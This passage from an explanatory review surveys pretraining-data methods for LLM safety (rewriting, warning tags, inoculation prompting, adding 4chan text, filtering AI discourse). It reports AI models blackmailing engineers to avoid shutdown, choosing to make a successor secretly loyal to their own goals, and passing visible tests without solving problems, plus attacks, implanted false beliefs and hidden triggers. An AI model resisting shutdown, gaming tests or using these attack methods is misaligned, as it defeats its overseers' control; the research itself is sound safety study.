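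Among the base models, the two with a delayed start were the safest under ordinary text generation, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. The delayed models also did best after post-training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the strongest results. Timing did not noticeably affect attacks that used optimised strings of characters, unless the model also used its harmfulness tags when generating text.

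Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a general grasp of language and the world before it can learn much from safety material, and that it may pick up only shallow rules if it meets that material too early. Their experiment can't confirm this, because a model that starts earlier also reads more rewritten text. They argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation, since more of this text did not consistently make the models safer. But quantity could still explain the results if a moderate amount works better than a large one. Giving every model the same amount at different times would show whether timing matters.

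The benefit of a delay is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works much less well when it begins 40% of the way through pretraining, because the models trained on different text in the meantime. Rathi and Radford's model trained on unfiltered medical text, while Sam and colleagues' models trained only on text that their classifiers did not rate unsafe.

### Do the models lose facts?

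Maini and colleagues say that rewriting lets models retain knowledge of events such as the Holocaust. Their average scores on general tests support the weaker claim that rewriting did no broad damage. Of the nine tests, TriviaQA comes closest to checking for lost details, and its score fell from 35.2% with raw text to 33.0% with rewritten pages. That drop would fit the loss of names and dates in the postcard example.

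The timing study suggests the opposite. The model trained on rewritten text from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages. Both results could be right, because the earlier one compares rewritten text with raw text and this one compares it with safe pages alone. But in Maini and colleagues' experiment, adding rewritten pages to the safe ones lowered the score slightly, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the later study.

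Neither study tested the models on the subjects of the rewritten pages. Researchers could easily do this with questions drawn from the original pages, such as where and when the lynchings on the postcard took place, how many people died and what the postcards were for. Comparing the answers of models trained on raw, filtered and rewritten text would show how much of the history models still learn from the rewritten text.

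### When removal works better than rewriting

Li and colleagues compared filtering with rewriting in an invented world of drugs and their effects, where they controlled all the training text. A model is allowed to tell a user that drug B leads to heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, but it must not help someone who asks which drug would cause heart failure. They trained small models of 135 million parameters on texts about these drugs, taught them to refuse the forbidden questions, and then attacked them.

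One attack, which supplied the beginning of the model's answer, succeeded 30.6% of the time after filtering and 43.0% after rewriting. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates rose to 43.2% and 62.0%. The rewritten texts described the bad outcome as dangerous, but a poisoner can still learn which drug to use from a warning that drug B causes heart failure.

Filtering was far from perfect because the models could work out the forbidden answers from the permitted texts about side effects. When Li and colleagues removed those texts as well, the attacks almost always failed, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

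Rewriting worked better than filtering in Maini and colleagues' experiment but worse in the invented-world experiment. A likely reason is that Maini and colleagues' harmful requests covered many subjects and mostly tested whether the model would comply, while the attacker in the invented world wants one particular fact. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that knowledge and propensities need different treatment. Explaining why something is harmful may improve a model's behaviour, but it does not keep a fact from an attacker if the explanation includes that fact.

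Rewriting can also fail to reduce prejudice. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on a collection in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. In one version, a language model rewrote these sentences while preserving their meaning, and discarded the few it could not clean up. This reduced the trained model's social bias surprisingly little. Removing all the toxic sentences reduced bias significantly and lowered performance slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance as much but reduced bias less, so having less text does not fully explain the improvement.

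The paper suggests that the rewriting model brought its own biases into the text. A rewrite that preserves the meaning may also preserve the prejudice, since a polite sentence that calls some group lazy still expresses a stereotype. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes a project to rewrite hate speech, concedes that the toxicity of some texts cannot be removed without changing their meaning.

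Rewriting works better against rude language itself. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the toxic parts of their training texts, and models trained on the result produced less toxic output. This method is reasonable for a developer who wants a chatbot to stop swearing, but it may do little to change the assumptions about people that the chatbot learns.

### Teaching falsehoods on purpose

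All these rewrites were meant to be true. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false ones. They reasoned that if a model that knows nothing about biological weapons is hard to retrain, a model with false beliefs about them might be even harder to retrain.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet falsify the scientific papers they used as examples of proxy knowledge. In the weaker version, it changed numbers, names and technical terms so that the text would still look plausible to a non-expert. The sample passage turns the anthrax bacterium into a cone-shaped organism called "Bacillus anthraxy". In the stronger version, it replaced the contents with jumbled school biology, so that anthrax became a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". The researchers mixed these texts into the final stage of pretraining.

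The falsified papers seemed to slow relearning slightly, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but otherwise did not improve on filtering alone. They often raised the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge, which is odd because false statements should not teach correct answers.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two speculative explanations. One is that the falsified papers still sounded like biology, so they may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the exam questions. The instructions for the weaker version make this plausible. Claude was supposed to leave common knowledge unchanged and falsify only material at college level or above, so a model could still learn some true biology from the papers.

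The other explanation is that Claude falsified each paper separately, so the errors did not add up to a consistent false belief. Suppose an editor makes a hundred copies of Beeton's recipe and replaces the mercury with a different harmless powder in each. Three unaltered copies also end up in the training data. A model that learns these frequencies gives mercury a probability of about 3% and each substitute about 1%. Mercury is still its best guess because only the true copies agree with one another.

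Researchers who have implanted false beliefs in models used documents that consistently support the same claim. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the usual training set is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, all supporting one false claim, such as a claim about Roman concrete or how to bake a cake. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 10,000 documents per claim, including news articles and textbook passages that take the claim for granted. Invented conversations worked as well as articles in *Believe It or Not* (2025), provided that the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words.

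Covering a whole field of science that way would take a lot of text. One false claim for each of the 6,178 terms on the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, with 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each for every claim, would come to about 124 billion tokens, more than a fifth of all the text used to train that paper's models. Fewer documents might be enough, but the claims would also have to be consistent with one another and with the true biology that the model should still learn.

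If rewriting did firmly implant a falsehood, the model would give a vaccine researcher the same wrong answer as a would-be poisoner, without warning either of them. By contrast, a trusted user can give a filtered model the papers it lacks.

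## Does a model heed a label on harmful text?

Unlike rewriting, annotation neither loses nor invents facts, but it works only if the model treats labelled text differently from unlabelled text. Researchers have tested labels ranging from a single marker to a short written review.

### Markers for good and bad sentences

In 2023 Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training, their scheme of marking text as good or bad, on small models of 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. A program scored each sentence to decide its marker, and the researchers prompted the trained models with the good marker. Earlier researchers had marked whole documents. Marking each sentence worked substantially better, perhaps because a page with one insult may be otherwise harmless.

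The team compared these markers with filtering on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal data, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide. On toxicity, a classifier gave an ordinary model's output an average score of 0.0141, where 1 means certainly toxic. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. Filtering came second on toxicity and personal data, and first on code style.

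But filtering reduced general ability more. The team estimated ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much larger one. On personal data and code, the filtered models scored worse than models trained with any other method, probably because they had fewer different texts to learn from and were trained repeatedly on the ones that remained. The measure is imperfect, though, because on a set of programming problems the filtered model did at least as well as the one trained with markers.

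The toxicity scores probably overstate how well both methods work. The same classifier scored the training text and the output, so a model that had learned to avoid only what this classifier detects would still score well.

Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts to provoke bad output, using the most successful prompts from each round as examples for the next. Conditional training and filtering held up best overall, but every method's scores got worse over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

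Labels worked better when they were present from the start of training. The team took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and added labels only to the remaining training data. These models always produced more unwanted text than models trained with labels throughout. On personal data, a model given labels late did as badly after one round of hostile prompts as a model trained with labels throughout did after ten.

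### A warning tag scattered through the page

Maini and colleagues instead labelled unsafe text by inserting a special tag, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions, at a rate of 5% of the text's length. They never put the tag in safe text. A model trained on such pages should learn to give the tag a probability of about 5% at each position in unsafe text and almost zero in safe text, so this probability can serve as a harm detector while the model writes.

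The researchers used this detector in a method called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers at once, extends each with likely next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Safe Beam Search adds a filter before that last step. For every extended answer $y$ in the set $C_t$ at step $t$, it calculates $p_\theta(\tau \mid y)$, the probability that the tag $\tau$ comes next, and discards the half of $C_t$ with the highest values. It then keeps the $k$ most probable answers from the remaining half.

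Suppose a parent asks about a baby's convulsions, and the program is considering four partial answers. Two have begun to recommend Beeton's powder, and the model gives the tag a 4% chance of coming next. The other two mention a doctor, and the tag's chance is 0.1%. The program drops the two answers about the powder, even if the model assigns them a higher probability as text. If all four recommended the powder, the program would still keep two, because it always discards half and sets no fixed limit on the tag's probability. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also switch back to ordinary text generation.

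After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against a model pretrained with tags, compared with about 30% for a model that had standard pretraining and tags only in its later instruction training. Maini and colleagues conclude that labels added late are brittle, which agrees with the earlier results on markers.

Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tags, however. The 8% figure matches the result for their complete method, and the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons alone had already reduced the rate to 20.0%. Tags and Safe Beam Search together may explain the rest of the fall, but the paper reports no model trained with tags on otherwise ordinary web text. The researchers varied the amount of tagging and found that 5% worked better than 3% or 10%, but those models were also trained on the rewritten data.

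### Asking for the fault during training

Markers and tags need a classifier to sort the good text from the bad. In October 2025, two teams described a method that needs only a sentence of instructions. The developer starts each training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model shows the trait less often than if it had been trained on the same examples without the instruction. The teams worked separately until they discovered the overlap, and agreed on the name *inoculation prompting*.

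Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a harmless example. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included no instruction about either habit, the model showed both in other conversations. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model rarely wrote in capitals but still often used Spanish.

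They then tried it on a more worrying problem called *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, for example by promoting anti-human views. Putting the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples almost eliminated this wider bad behaviour, though the model still wrote insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings. For one, they collected about 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and abusive from a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's views. An editor who removed these replies for their abuse would have lost the persuasive writing too. The team instead trained a model on all of them with an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post".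 Four of the five instructions they tried made the finished model less abusive than a model that was only told to be polite when in use. Its replies also became slightly more persuasive, as scored by a language model.

In another setting, every training example was code that passed the one visible test without solving the problem. With two of the four instructions, the trained model solved more problems properly than it had before training. The other settings involved excessive agreement with users and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Inoculation reduced the unwanted trait in both, though not with every instruction.

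### Why would asking for a trait prevent it?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. Suppose that without the instruction, the model gives a Spanish opening word a probability of 0.001. The loss at that position is about 6.9, and the easiest way to lower it is to make the model more likely to use Spanish everywhere. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1. The model then has little left to learn about Spanish, but the capital letters are as surprising as before.

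Several results fit this account. An instruction that described insecure code worked, but a similarly worded one that left out the errors did not. In another test, the researchers first trained a smaller model to answer in Spanish whenever it was given "You are Bob". After that, "You are Bob" worked almost as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, because the model now associated Bob with Spanish. The same method worked less well with "Alice" and capital letters.

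Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best drew out a trait before training also tended to suppress it best afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across settings. A developer can therefore compare instructions before training, provided that the model follows instructions. The comparison was no use for one of the team's base models, which did not follow them.

Other results are harder to explain. Wichers and colleagues got good results with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" and much worse ones with "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Tan and colleagues found that telling a model to hate owls kept it from becoming fond of them, but telling it to love birds did not. In that case, the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the meaning of the sentence.

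If surprise is the explanation, inoculation should work much better on propensities than on knowledge. An instruction can prepare a model for rude text because the model already knows how to be rude, but no general instruction can prepare it for a fact it has never seen. A model told that it recommends dangerous remedies could not guess that Beeton's recipe calls for six grains of grey powder, so training would still teach it the dose.

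### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model may lose a trait only under ordinary conditions. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still draw the trait out fairly easily, and they distinguish their method from unlearning for that reason. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models looked well behaved on the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction. Some of these prompts were innocent, and some even meant the opposite of the instruction. Training a model on its own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

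A developer who ran only the standard tests would therefore think the trait was gone. Users could also trigger it by accident, since they don't need to ask for anything bad.

Inoculation can also make a model more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour when someone asks for it, as happened in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. The researchers suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests. In their early experiments, inoculation also seemed to protect less well after longer training, possibly because the model gradually loses its original understanding of the instruction. People can show a similar pattern, known as the sleeper effect, in which a disclaimer loses its influence while the message keeps some.

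Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that mixing in clean, closely matched examples can turn weak poisoned data into a hidden trigger, so it is not a reliable remedy. Whether this happens may depend on the prompts that accompany the clean examples.

### Keeping the instruction off the clean examples

Ordinary inoculation puts the same instruction, which asks for the unwanted trait, in front of every training example, so the model never sees the wanted trait without that request. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (September 2026) assume that 5% of a developer's examples are clean and that the rest mix wanted and unwanted traits. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, keeps the instruction only on the mixed examples. The clean ones appear under many different ordinary prompts, including some that forbid the unwanted trait,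 and the developer repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training data.

The researchers tested this on six pairs of traits, such as writing in French and writing in capitals, or helping a user weigh a decision and giving dangerous medical advice. The stratified version reduced unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts in all six, and on average it kept more of the wanted trait. In the three tests with harmful advice, it also led to less emergent misalignment than ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples with the instruction still attached brought only part of the improvement, so the varied prompts also helped.

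Unwanted behaviour rose substantially when the researchers misclassified harmful examples as clean, but misclassifying clean examples as harmful made little difference. A developer can therefore treat every doubtful example as harmful. Doing so with a filter would be wasteful because the filter would discard those examples.

These experiments also came close to comparing labels directly with removal. A model trained only on the clean 5% learned much less of the wanted trait, and repeating those examples to fill the whole training run made its answers much worse. When the researchers had enough clean examples to fill the training set without repetition, the model showed less unwanted behaviour than the stratified one, averaged over all the ordinary prompts. Removal therefore works better when there is plenty of clean text, and labels are more useful when almost every example contains something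 worth learning alongside something harmful.

Even with the stratified version, anyone could still elicit the unwanted trait by explicitly asking for it. When the researchers replaced some of the mixed examples with clean ones but kept the instruction, the trait weakened roughly in proportion to the share they replaced. They also tied the trait to a password, which a company could delete from its users' messages before the model reads them.

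### Labels that give reasons

Corrections for human readers seem to work well when they explain what is wrong, and a label for a model can also include an explanation. In *Introspective X Training*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) put written critiques in front of training documents. A language model rated each document for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then wrote one or two sentences about it. For comparison, the researchers trained another model with only a short label rating quality from low to high.

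They continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a broad mixture of text, labelling about 15% of it. The model trained with critiques averaged 55.7% on eight tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The model trained with short labels averaged 53.1%, and one trained without labels averaged 49.6%, even though it too could have a critique in its prompt during the tests. Compared with short labels, critiques raised the score on one mathematics test by 18 points and lowered it on another by five.

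The critiques rated quality, so these results don't show whether a model would heed a written warning about harm. A critique warning of the mercury in Beeton's recipe would teach the model something true, but someone could also prompt the model with that warning to get the recipe, as they could with a marker for bad text.

The benefit also depended on including a label in the prompt when the model was used. In Cui and colleagues' tests with short labels, their models performed about as well without the label as models with ordinary training. The models had evidently learned what good mathematics looks like, but they produced it reliably only when the prompt included a label for high quality.

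### What does a label change?

Since the harmful text stays in training, a label may change only the conditions under which a behaviour appears. *Token inoculation* is designed to control in this way when a model uses dangerous knowledge. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) further trained several models on papers about dangerous biology, with a special token before each hazardous sentence. They then used one set of questions to teach the models to answer when the token came before the answer and to refuse when it was absent.

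Before this training, one of the models, with 14 billion parameters, answered 79.2% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Afterwards, it got 17.9% without the token, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. Its average score on general questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. That is better for ordinary users than training on refusals alone, which reduced the general score to 47.9%. But the model still has the dangerous knowledge, as the researchers intended.

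Typing the token into a question slightly raised the refusal rate, from 86.3% to 88.8%, instead of getting the model to answer, probably because training had always put the token directly before the answer. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep users from writing in that position. Lee and colleagues assume the model is run this way and exclude attackers who have its parameters, since such attackers could put the token anywhere.

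Another experiment shows how much harmful behaviour a model can still learn from labelled text. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the label is a new token whose meaning the model learns during training. The models behaved much better without the token in the prompt, but adding it raised their misalignment sharply, to roughly the level of a comparison model given the same prompt. The paper concludes that the method does not remove the tendency to give risky advice. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) proposes deleting such a token from the model before release so that nobody can type it. That would make the behaviour harder to trigger, but the rest of the model would still contain whatever it had learned.

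Labels do sometimes reduce what a model learns. When Tan and colleagues inoculated their smaller model against Spanish, its probability of answering a neutral prompt in Spanish soon stopped rising during training. In the Reddit experiment, the inoculated model was less abusive than the uninoculated one even when a prompt asked it to be mean. If it had only learned to limit its abuse to such requests, it should have been at least as abusive as the uninoculated model when it received one.

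A label can limit how much of a habit such as rudeness a model acquires and when the habit appears, but with a dangerous fact it can mainly control when the model reveals the fact. That may be enough for a company that controls the prompt, the tokens and the way the model generates text. But a person who downloads an open-weight model controls all of these, and can also fine-tune the model until the label no longer matters.

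## Must a model know about harm in order to refuse it?

Rewriting and annotation both let a model read about harm, and some researchers think it must do so to learn to refuse it. Maini and colleagues drew that conclusion when training on only the safest pages made their model less safe. They compare good training to a good upbringing, in which children learn about violence and injustice in a classroom where someone can explain them. Richard Whiteing made a similar argument against Bowdler in 1916.

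Refusing a harmful request doesn't always require knowing about the harm. A chemist's assistant may turn away a lethal prescription because he knows enough about poisons to see that it would kill the patient, or because he can't read it, and the patient is safe either way.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the case for exposing models to harmful material by adding toxic text to the training data. (A different Li led the study of invented drugs, *Beyond Safe Data*.) Shayne Longpre and others had earlier found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. Li, Chen and colleagues wondered whether filtering also made toxicity harder to remove in post-training.

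They started with C4, a collection of web pages that its makers had filtered for toxic content, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from zero to 25% in steps of five points. At each step they trained two models with one billion parameters each.

Increasing the share of 4chan text, up to 20%, made the base models' output more toxic. But more 4chan text also made the models better at judging whether a text was toxic, and a moderate amount slightly improved their general knowledge.

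The researchers then looked for toxicity inside the models with *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They fitted one to each attention head, a component that carries information between positions in a text, using 8,960 texts that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. In the model trained on data that was 25% 4chan, the probes were only about one point more accurate on average, but more of them were very accurate.

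The researchers used the best 30 of those heads for *steering*. While the model writes, a program shifts the activity in these heads away from the direction associated with toxicity. The table shows the results for clean models and models trained with 10% 4chan data. An automatic tool rated toxicity from 0 to 100. ToxiGen contains prompts about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings chosen because they draw out toxic continuations. A higher loss means the model predicts ordinary web text less well.

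| Training text and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, weak steering lowered the 4chan model's score by 33 points and the clean model's by only five, with almost the same small increase in loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's advantage nearly disappeared with heavier steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity and loss as strong steering of the clean one.

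Shares of toxic data above 10% helped less, although the steered models trained on them were still less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general rule, since the best amount probably depends on the size of the model and its training set.

Developers rely more on post-training than on steering, so the researchers tried two common kinds. Training on example answers gave nearly the same ToxiGen score for the clean model (39.3) and the one with 10% 4chan data (37.6). Training on pairs of answers, one marked as better, gave 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the other. Perhaps exposure to 4chan helps more with the second method because that method also shows the model an answer to avoid.

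It is less certain that 4chan's toxicity caused the benefit, because forum posts are also shorter, more informal and more argumentative than most web pages. Adding the same number of polite forum posts to C4 instead would show how much of the benefit comes from the abuse.

### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues explain their result with geometry. A model seems to represent many concepts, or *features*, as directions in the space of its internal activity. If it has more features than dimensions, some of the directions have to overlap, and steering the model away from one feature disturbs others. They define the *entanglement* of feature $i$ as

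$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction of the feature. The product of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, so a developer can change it alone. An entanglement of 1 means that it lies on the same line as another feature. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions interfere too: pushing a model away from one pushes it towards the other.

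Suppose a model has to fit three features into two dimensions. If it spaces them evenly, each has an entanglement of 0.5. It could instead put toxicity at right angles to the other two and leave those two on a single line. Toxicity would then have an entanglement of 0, and the other two would each have 1. A developer could remove toxicity without side effects but could not separate the other two features.

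To find out what determines the arrangement, the researchers trained tiny models with four internal dimensions on sequences from three random processes. Each process produced four distinct sequences, making twelve features. They made one process rarer than the others and trained ten models on each mixture. The rare process's features were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8 as the process became more common.

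By analogy, a model may represent toxicity in almost the same direction as an unrelated concept because toxicity is so rare in filtered web text. Adding more toxic text to the training data would then give toxicity a direction of its own. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence from the larger models is indirect. The probes became more accurate, which shows that the models represented toxicity more clearly but doesn't show that its direction had moved away from those of other concepts.

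### From insults to harmful requests

A model that avoids insults may still help someone who wants to poison another person. Li and colleagues ran one test of harmful requests, using 200 prompts and optimised strings of characters. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% 4chan data. So exposure to toxic text did not by itself make the model harder to attack.

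With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference of 15 prompts is small enough to be due to chance, and strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's predictions the most. The experiment is good evidence that exposure to toxic language can make a model easier to detoxify, but weak evidence that it helps a model refuse.

### Refusing what is unfamiliar

Rathi and Radford tested refusal more directly and found that a model can be better at refusing health questions when it has learned less about medicine. They took the largest of the models whose training data they had filtered for medical content, which could already chat, and trained them to refuse health questions in a single sentence while answering ordinary requests as usual. Then they gave the models new questions of both kinds and had Claude Sonnet 4 identify the refusals. They repeated the training three times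 with different random seeds.

The model trained with medical words replaced with placeholders refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did worst, because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

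A refusal rate can double only if it starts at 50% or less, so the unfiltered model still answered at least half of the questions it had been trained to refuse. More refusal training might have narrowed the gap. The questions were also ordinary ones people search for, not attempts to trick the model.

Rathi and Radford think the model learned to tell words it had trained on from words it had not. A question about catheters looks unfamiliar to a model that has never trained on the word, so refusal training only has to teach the model to refuse unfamiliar questions. This would also explain why masking brought no benefit, since a model trained with masking still reads the medical words during pretraining, so they are not really unfamiliar. Document filtering may also make the two kinds of words harder to tell apart, because it leaves some medical words in pages that are mostly about something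 else.

The same method can't work for toxicity. Many insults use words that also appear in harmless sentences, such as "pig" or "vermin", so a model has to understand how a speaker is using them. Li and colleagues could therefore be right that a model needs examples of abuse to recognise it, even if a model can refuse medical questions without having learned any medicine.

However, unfamiliarity only roughly indicates what a text is about. Probes could separate medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the probes did worse in the filtered models at separating words in neurology papers from words in infectious disease papers, because both subjects are unfamiliar to a model that has learned neither. Rathi and Radford conclude that a developer who filters out several subjects can't expect fine control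 over each of them.

A developer may want a model to refuse someone who asks how much mercury would kill a baby, but to tell a parent what to do after a child's convulsion. A model that refuses whatever looks medical would turn both away. It might also miss a dangerous question that is asked in everyday words and so doesn't look medical. Refusing every question is more acceptable on a subject that few people have an innocent reason to ask about, such as making a virus more infectious.

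### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues also explain why filtering worked so well for them when Maini's and Li's teams had disappointing results. They argue that filtering suppresses knowledge but not propensities. Facts about a virus are precise, and a model can learn them only from the small share of documents that contain them. A model can learn to be rude or obliging from almost any text, because doing so takes no precise information. On this view, the advice to expose models to harmful material is right for propensities but wrong for dangerous facts.

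To test the idea, the researchers attacked two chat models from Maini and colleagues' project, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. In one attack, the prompt contained several harmful requests followed by helpful answers, so that the model would continue the pattern. In another, they fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful examples for about 1,200 steps. They then measured how often the models complied with 250 new requests.

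The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to the prompts full of examples. Circuit breaking protected both models well. Training the models to comply but give incompetent help was largely ineffective.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't separate knowledge from propensity. The biology models were four times as large, their training text had been filtered differently, and the researchers tested them mainly with exam questions. For the harmful requests, the grader considered both whether the model tried to help and whether it succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that such small models behave like the best ones. A cleaner experiment would remove one dangerous subject from a model's training text, then score separately how often the model tries to help with that subject and how often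 its help is correct.

Some developers already divide the work in a similar way. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual material and sensitive personal information from the pretraining text. Someone's phone number is a good example of a precise fact that a model would not guess from having learned to be polite. The developers left the principles the model should follow to post-training, where a model trained specifically for safety was one of the final model's two teachers.

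### What models learn from reading about AI

The hypothesis is harder to reconcile with a study of how models behave when acting as AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave from what people write about AI. Novels, news and research papers describe many machines that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. A model playing an AI assistant may predict that the assistant would do the same.

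Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering for *Deep Ignorance*, also worked on this study, and its models have the same size and design as the ones in that paper. One model trained on unfiltered text. For another, the researchers used a word list to filter out about 9% of the pretraining documents, which removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent beings. Two more models trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems acting badly in difficult situations, while the other's showed them acting well and explained why they rejected the alternative.

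The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, a model designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers asked every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders. A model choosing at random would give misaligned answers 50% of the time.

The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether what the model learned applied to situations the documents didn't cover. The last column of the table shows results on the 2,671 covered questions after post-training, when the model was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

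| Training text | Misaligned answers, base model | Held-out questions, base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Filtering clearly changed a propensity here, since a filtered model that was just guessing would have moved towards 50%. But the benefit fell from 14 points to six after post-training. O'Brien and colleagues were also concerned with safeguards that survive an attack, which these figures don't measure. In a separate test with narrowly unsafe training data, even the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

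The two studies can be reconciled if the success of filtering depends less on whether its target is a fact or a tendency than on how easy it is to pick out the text that teaches it, as may be the case. A model's expectations about AI systems come largely from text about AI, which a word list can find, but no word list can find all the pages that teach a model to be obliging or rude. The relevant text is often hard to pick out. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) makes a similar point about data that showed good behaviour in its original context.

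### Good examples and bad ones

Adding good examples worked far better than filtering, though it lowered scores on general tests by two to four points. This is the study's best evidence that reading about harm helps a model, because many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers deceiving people or seizing power and decides against it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about such choices.

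A model can apparently learn what to avoid from documents that explain it, without reading stories of hostile machines. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples to filtered text, the base model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, compared with 9% when they added the same examples to unfiltered text. After post-training, the two models did about equally well.

The model trained on extra bad examples was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li's result may explain this, since early exposure to bad behaviour could make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

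The effect reversed when the researchers added the bad documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training, or only at the very end. The finished models then gave misaligned answers 42% to 43% of the time. The researchers have no clear explanation for the difference, and they trained only one model of each kind, so a developer should not count on bad examples to improve a model.

The kind of good example mattered too. Tice and colleagues tried adding kind and reliable AI characters to public-domain fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than direct descriptions of AI systems making difficult choices. Much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and a model may not connect Huck's adventures with a choice it might face, such as how to design its successor. The direct descriptions also resembled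 the test questions more closely, so the results may overstate how well they would work in real use, where behaving well over a long task is harder than picking the right letter in a multiple-choice test.

Stories may still work when the characters explain their reasons. Steen, Le and colleagues wrote on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in May 2026 that models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. They added that Anthropic saw a need for better safety training after Claude 4. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company later trained Claude on stories about characters who choose differently and explain why blackmail is wrong. These stories have to mention blackmail, much as a useful note on Beeton's powder has to mention the mercury.
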